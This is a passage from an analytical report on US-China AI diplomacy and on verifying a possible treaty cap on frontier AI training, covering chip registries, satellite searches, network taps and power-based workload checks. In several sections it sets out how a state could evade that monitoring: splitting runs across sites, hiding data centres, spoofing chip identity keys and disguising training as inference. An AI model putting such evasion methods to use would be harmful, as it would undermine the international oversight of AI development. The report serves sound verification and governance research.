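"Control" is also ambiguous. AI safety researchers use it to mean that people can correct a system or shut it down, while a Party official may use it to mean that a chatbot does not criticise the Party. China's mandatory assessments deal mostly with such content, so Beijing can be sincere about control and still not test a model for the dangers the Qiushi essay describes.

The evidence on the other side is mostly about what Beijing does. In August 2025 the government set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chinese developers keep releasing the world's most capable open-weight models. Beijing also plans to keep expanding its military use of AI, as Li said in A Coruña.

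Some Chinese commentators also see the talks as proof of China's strength. Asia Times (2026) describes state media arguing that Washington asked for an AI meeting because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected further American restrictions but thought these would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. A government that believed this would see little reason to accept a cap now, since it could expect better terms later.

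China's leaders may fear an uncontrolled AI and still want Chinese companies to catch up, especially if they expect the Americans to build one first. The evidence suggests that China would welcome shared tests, warnings and perhaps some rules for everyone, but I have found no public statement in which it accepts a slower pace for its own developers.

### Washington's objections

The American position would be an obstacle even if China offered a limit. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent said in September, while he was preparing the talks, that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

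The Trump administration has accepted a dialogue on the condition that it does not lead to international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports both positions.

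Trump has softened a little on guardrails. After meeting Xi in September, he said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November he told CBS that he didn't mind them unless they put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*). He was wrong about China, which has mandatory assessments. But if he believes it, he will see any American restraint as a concession to a rival that has offered nothing in return. Better information about Chinese rules might help, and a dialogue is a reasonable place to provide it.

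The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). AsiaOne expects the meeting to deal with tariff cuts and the two countries' trade truce. Washington had pared down the agenda by July, when sources described the summit as a backdrop for Trump and Xi (Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The two presidents could still use their meeting to define what counts as an incident or name the people who will answer the channel. Outsiders would learn more about their intentions from either step than from another statement on human control.

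### What two countries can do alone

Talks between two governments have practical advantages over a summit of ninety countries. No other country can block the text, and the two sides can discuss accidents that neither would describe in front of an audience. They can also exchange concessions on different subjects, such as a tariff cut for a safety measure. The Lima agreement suggests that such talks can produce a promise that a large meeting could not get from the same governments.

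So far the United States and China have produced a sentence on nuclear weapons, a dialogue and an unfinished communication channel. This is some progress, since no large summit has set up a direct line between the two governments, but it does not limit what either country may build.

Two-party talks also break down easily. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with AI talks. The AI dialogue is now held under a trade process whose truce expires on 10 January 2027, so a trade dispute over soybeans, for example, could interrupt discussions about dangerous models. The UN's Global Dialogue would meet regardless.

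The talks exclude all other countries, including those that an accident would harm. Australia has no part in them, although an American model entered an Australian system. Russia, Iran and North Korea have made no commitments through the talks. The published agenda does not include domestic surveillance.

An agreement between two powers can spread to other states. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Moscow later pressed North Korea to join. China could put similar pressure on Russia and North Korea today, because Russian companies depend on Chinese AI models and North Korea gets much of its equipment through Chinese smugglers. But China abstained from the 2024 vote in which Russia ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. To press either country to accept an AI limit, China would have to want that limit much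 more than it wanted those sanctions enforced.

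## Whether secret AI development could be detected

If the United States and China ever agreed to cap their training runs, each would need a way to detect secret runs on the other's territory. No such cap is in sight, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might check one, and nearly all their proposals start from compute. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why. Developers cannot build frontier models without compute, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The machines also fill large sites, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms.

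### What a large training run leaves behind

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more (an operation is a single addition or multiplication), and a government decides to carry one out in secret. It has Nvidia H100s, AI chips that went on sale in 2022. Assume that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The run then takes

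10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. The government could use 29,000 chips for 100 days. It could also use 1,000 chips for about eight years, which would be much easier to hide, but competitors would have overtaken the model long before training ended.

At $30,000 each, 29,000 chips cost about $870 million. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts of power, as much as 5,500 American homes use, so the project would need about 35 megawatts. It would also need staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

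How much an inspector could find depends heavily on where the treaty caps training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements, four of which specify a training limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under the assumptions above, a run at the highest limit takes 290,000 chips for 100 days, while a run at the lowest takes 290 chips for the same time.

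### How the footprint shrinks

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite one estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year, and another that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both rates held, the project in the example would shrink quickly.

| Years from now | H100s needed for 100 days | Power, using the newest chips |
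|---|---|---|
| **0** | 29,000 | 35 megawatts |
| **1** | 9,600 | 7 megawatts |
| **2** | 3,200 | 1.5 megawatts |
| **3** | 1,100 | 0.3 megawatts |

After three years, a government could train an equally capable model with about as much electricity as 290 American homes use. Both estimates date from 2024 or earlier, and Scher and Thiergart warn that progress could speed up once AI does more of the research. A treaty meant to stop governments from reaching a given capability would therefore have to lower its cap every year, and inspectors would eventually have to look for very small sites.

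The problem is less severe if the treaty mainly covers the newest capabilities, because whoever has the most compute will usually reach those first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that no government can prevent a given capability from spreading indefinitely. It describes verification as a way to monitor the frontier so that others have time to prepare defences.

A cheat could also split a training run across several sites. Google has already trained Gemini models across more than one data centre. If splitting the run in the example took 30 percent more compute, eight sites with about 4,700 chips each would be enough, and each would draw less than 6 megawatts.

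### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Owners would report their AI chips to a central registry and update it at every sale. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips and check a random sample of serial numbers. Cameras would then show whether anyone removed chips.

Tracking new chips is fairly practical because fewer than twenty plants make them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today.

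The registry would be least reliable for chips that already exist. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million, enough for more than thirty runs like the one in the example. A government planning to cheat would keep some of its chips off the registry from the start or buy more through front companies.

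Chips could also report their own locations. A signal takes time to travel, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Siberia. But if a state extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, it could have another device answer in the chip's place.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre mainly through its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings of that size have. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. They cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

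The single 35-megawatt site in the example would therefore be visible if nobody tried to hide it, but the eight smaller sites might not be. Electricity records would help only a little, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night. A determined state could build underground, or inside a factory that already has heavy cooling, and generate its own power.

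A state might also try to hide a data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (RAND, 2026) found that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect such a site, and that it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a frontier model. It adds that few companies have the necessary experience, so hiring one would create more potential informants.

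Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal. They acknowledge that there is little research on deliberate concealment and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than the public record shows. If governments tracked all new chips, they would mainly need to search for chips that already existed when a treaty began.

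Once a building looks suspicious, inspectors have to get inside. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no government has ever demanded one of the challenge inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. AMC Insights (2026) argues that governments do not demand them when a great power backs the suspect. It proposes that unusual readings from a monitoring network should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. China and Russia could still refuse an inspection, but their refusal would itself be evidence.

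### Checking what known chips are doing

A government could also carry out a secret run inside a data centre it has declared. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips are computing, ideally without learning the design of the models.

One approach is to have chips record their own use. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of everything the chip trains. This would give the most complete view, but it depends on security that has often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A country that makes its own chips could also design a weakness into them. Replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion, by the RAND paper's figures. Current AI chips also have a protected mode that shields code and data even from the chip's owner, but according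 to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it does not yet work across several chips at once, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can inspect them and engineers can add them to existing data centres. One such device, the network tap, copies samples of the data passing between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that leaves a cluster and recording a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint in a secure facility to find out whether the operator had sent out the results of undeclared work. An operator might hide messages in the timing of the signals, so the design includes a device to remove such hidden channels.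 Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Another method combines power meters with spot checks. The operator declares what its chips have done, and inspectors repeat random parts of the work on a cluster both sides trust. They then use the meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. It is hard to measure this precisely enough. If inspectors could measure a site's compute only to within 5 percent, a declared site with 600,000 chips could hide the whole run in the example. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory, and an operator could pass off secret work as these repeated calculations.

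Power readings might also distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. Scher and Thiergart think a state could defeat a simple version of this check by making its training about 20 percent less efficient so that it resembled inference. They suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly, record the power pattern of permitted work, and return only if the pattern changes. Researchers are now testing the idea on hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of electrical current from an Nvidia H200, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the same problem. Tests on single chips are a useful start, but inspectors would face thousands of chips and an operator trying to fool them.

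The simplest method may be to restrict the network connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while sending a chatbot's answers to users takes very little data. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions but could hardly train a frontier model together. Scher and Thiergart think this is possible with existing equipment. However, the limits would hamper services that produce images or video, and they would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

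The working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines several of these methods in a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. The system includes random sampling of records the operator can no longer change, repeated calculations on different kinds of trusted hardware, and physical monitoring.

### People who might talk

Any of the hundreds of employees on a secret AI project could reveal it. A whistleblower programme could offer them money and a safe way to report. Scher cites an American programme for financial fraud that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he suggests adding asylum for informants and their families. The RAND paper proposes regular private meetings between inspectors and staff. If everyone had to attend, the authorities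 would find it harder to tell who had talked. Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. Intelligence agencies could recruit sources and intercept messages without the government's permission.

A determined state would keep the project small, choose loyal staff and watch them closely. It would also need fewer people as AI took over more of the engineering. The RAND paper therefore calls the effectiveness of all these detection methods unclear, though they would need relatively little preparation.

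They may also be the best way to find secret research into better algorithms. Scher cites a finding that developers came up with about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100s provide. He considers such small experiments effectively undetectable from the outside. But many ideas fail at larger scale, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to find out which ones worked.

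### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to design and install. They rated feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if the method needed an innovation that a group of fewer than 200 experts could probably produce in a year.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | High | Less than 1 year |
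| **Counting chips on site** | High | Less than 1 year |
| **Satellite images** | High | Less than 1 year |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | High | Less than 1 year |
| **Limits on connections between chips** | High | Less than 1 year |
| **Power patterns, with brief access to code** | High | Less than 2 years |
| **Chips that report their location** | High | 2 to 4 years |
| **Protected computing on AI chips** | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
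| **Repeating parts of declared work** | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| **Tamper-proof monitoring device beside each chip** | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of these estimates and call their assumptions "very optimistic". They assume that governments want to control AI as urgently as the United States wanted to prevent terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. They work at MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so they have a reason to hope that verification is possible.

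The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly finds that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The RAND paper is more cautious about the technical methods, concluding that states would probably be able to evade them until engineers have built and attacked them much more thoroughly.

Two years after the estimates, the technical methods are still mostly designs and small experiments. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a workshop were still planning small demonstrations of network taps. A method for checking an AI system without exposing its secrets has gone further. Lawfare describes a demonstration of it by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the testing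 code before it ran, although Anthropic was cooperating. The slow progress doesn't prove the estimates wrong, since no government has made the effort on which they were based.

### What inspectors would face in each state

Research on verification mostly has the United States and China in mind, so its lessons for Russia, Iran and North Korea are partly inference.

**China** has the most to hide and the best means of hiding it. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China that it has not traced to a particular company, and the run in the example would use less than 3 percent of them. China also makes its own AI chips, so a registry that relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, would miss some of its supply. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres. A Chinese engineer who contacted them would risk prison, and a promise of asylum would do little good unless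 the engineer could leave the country.

Beijing lets international inspectors visit its chemical plants, so it does not oppose all inspection. One of Jin Liang's objections to the A Coruña document was that compliance would be hard to verify. If that objection was sincere, better verification methods could answer it. Some Chinese academics are also studying the problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. But Beijing has not said that it would open its data centres to inspectors, and the United States would have to open American companies' sites in return.

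**Russia** has plenty of land and electricity but few advanced chips. Because its chips come through intermediaries abroad, investigators can look for a large project in other countries' customs and sales records without entering Russia. A supply of Chinese chips would make this harder unless Beijing shared its data. Many Russian specialists have emigrated and might hear from former colleagues, but those who stayed would take a serious risk by talking. Russia refused to resume nuclear inspections in 2022, so it is unlikely to admit inspectors soon.

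**Iran** would have trouble gathering 29,000 advanced chips under sanctions, and foreign intelligence agencies watch it closely. These agencies discovered its underground enrichment plant at Fordow before it opened. But the IAEA still does not know exactly where the newer plant at Isfahan is, so Iran can keep some sites hidden. Its leaders would probably fear that declaring their data centres would help enemies target them. The RAND paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite this risk, but each could deter an attack in a way Iran cannot.

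**North Korea** is the most closed of the four, and inspectors could expect almost no help from its citizens, whose families may suffer if they defect. But the country is so short of electricity that most of it looks dark in satellite photographs at night. A steady load of 35 megawatts would probably attract attention, and so would buying enough chips to use that much power. The regime could more easily rent computing power abroad, using false identities like those its IT workers already have. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

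### Why military use is harder to check

Most of these methods work because training a frontier model takes so much hardware, but military AI often needs less. Sixteen H100s would need almost 500 years to finish the training run in the example, while Chang Guang Satellite Technology trained its system for spotting military objects on sixteen slower chips. An army that adapts an open-weight model may need even less hardware.

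The RAND paper includes military limits among the rules inspectors might check. For example, a treaty could forbid developers from training frontier models on weapons data, and inspectors could look for such data in declared training runs. But the paper adds that small systems may often be good enough for narrow military tasks. Power sensors would probably miss these systems because their power use would fall within the margin of error. A leak would also be unlikely because few people would need to know about them.

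An AI system's use is harder to check than its training because the use can change after inspectors leave. A drone that waits for a person to approve each target can have the same camera, chip and explosive as one that attacks on its own, and differ only in a setting or a few lines of software. Inspectors could compare the software on a sample of drones with an approved version, but the army could install another version just before a battle.

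Checking the software would also endanger the inspected country, because an enemy who had read a drone's targeting code could fool it more easily. Governments could build AI data centres away from military bases, as Scher and Thiergart advise, but a limit on military use would require inspectors to examine the weapons themselves.

A military system that depends on a frontier model too large to run on a drone may be easier to watch. Inspectors could in principle record how the army used the model if the developer kept every copy in a few monitored data centres. That is no longer possible for the open-weight models that Chinese companies have released.
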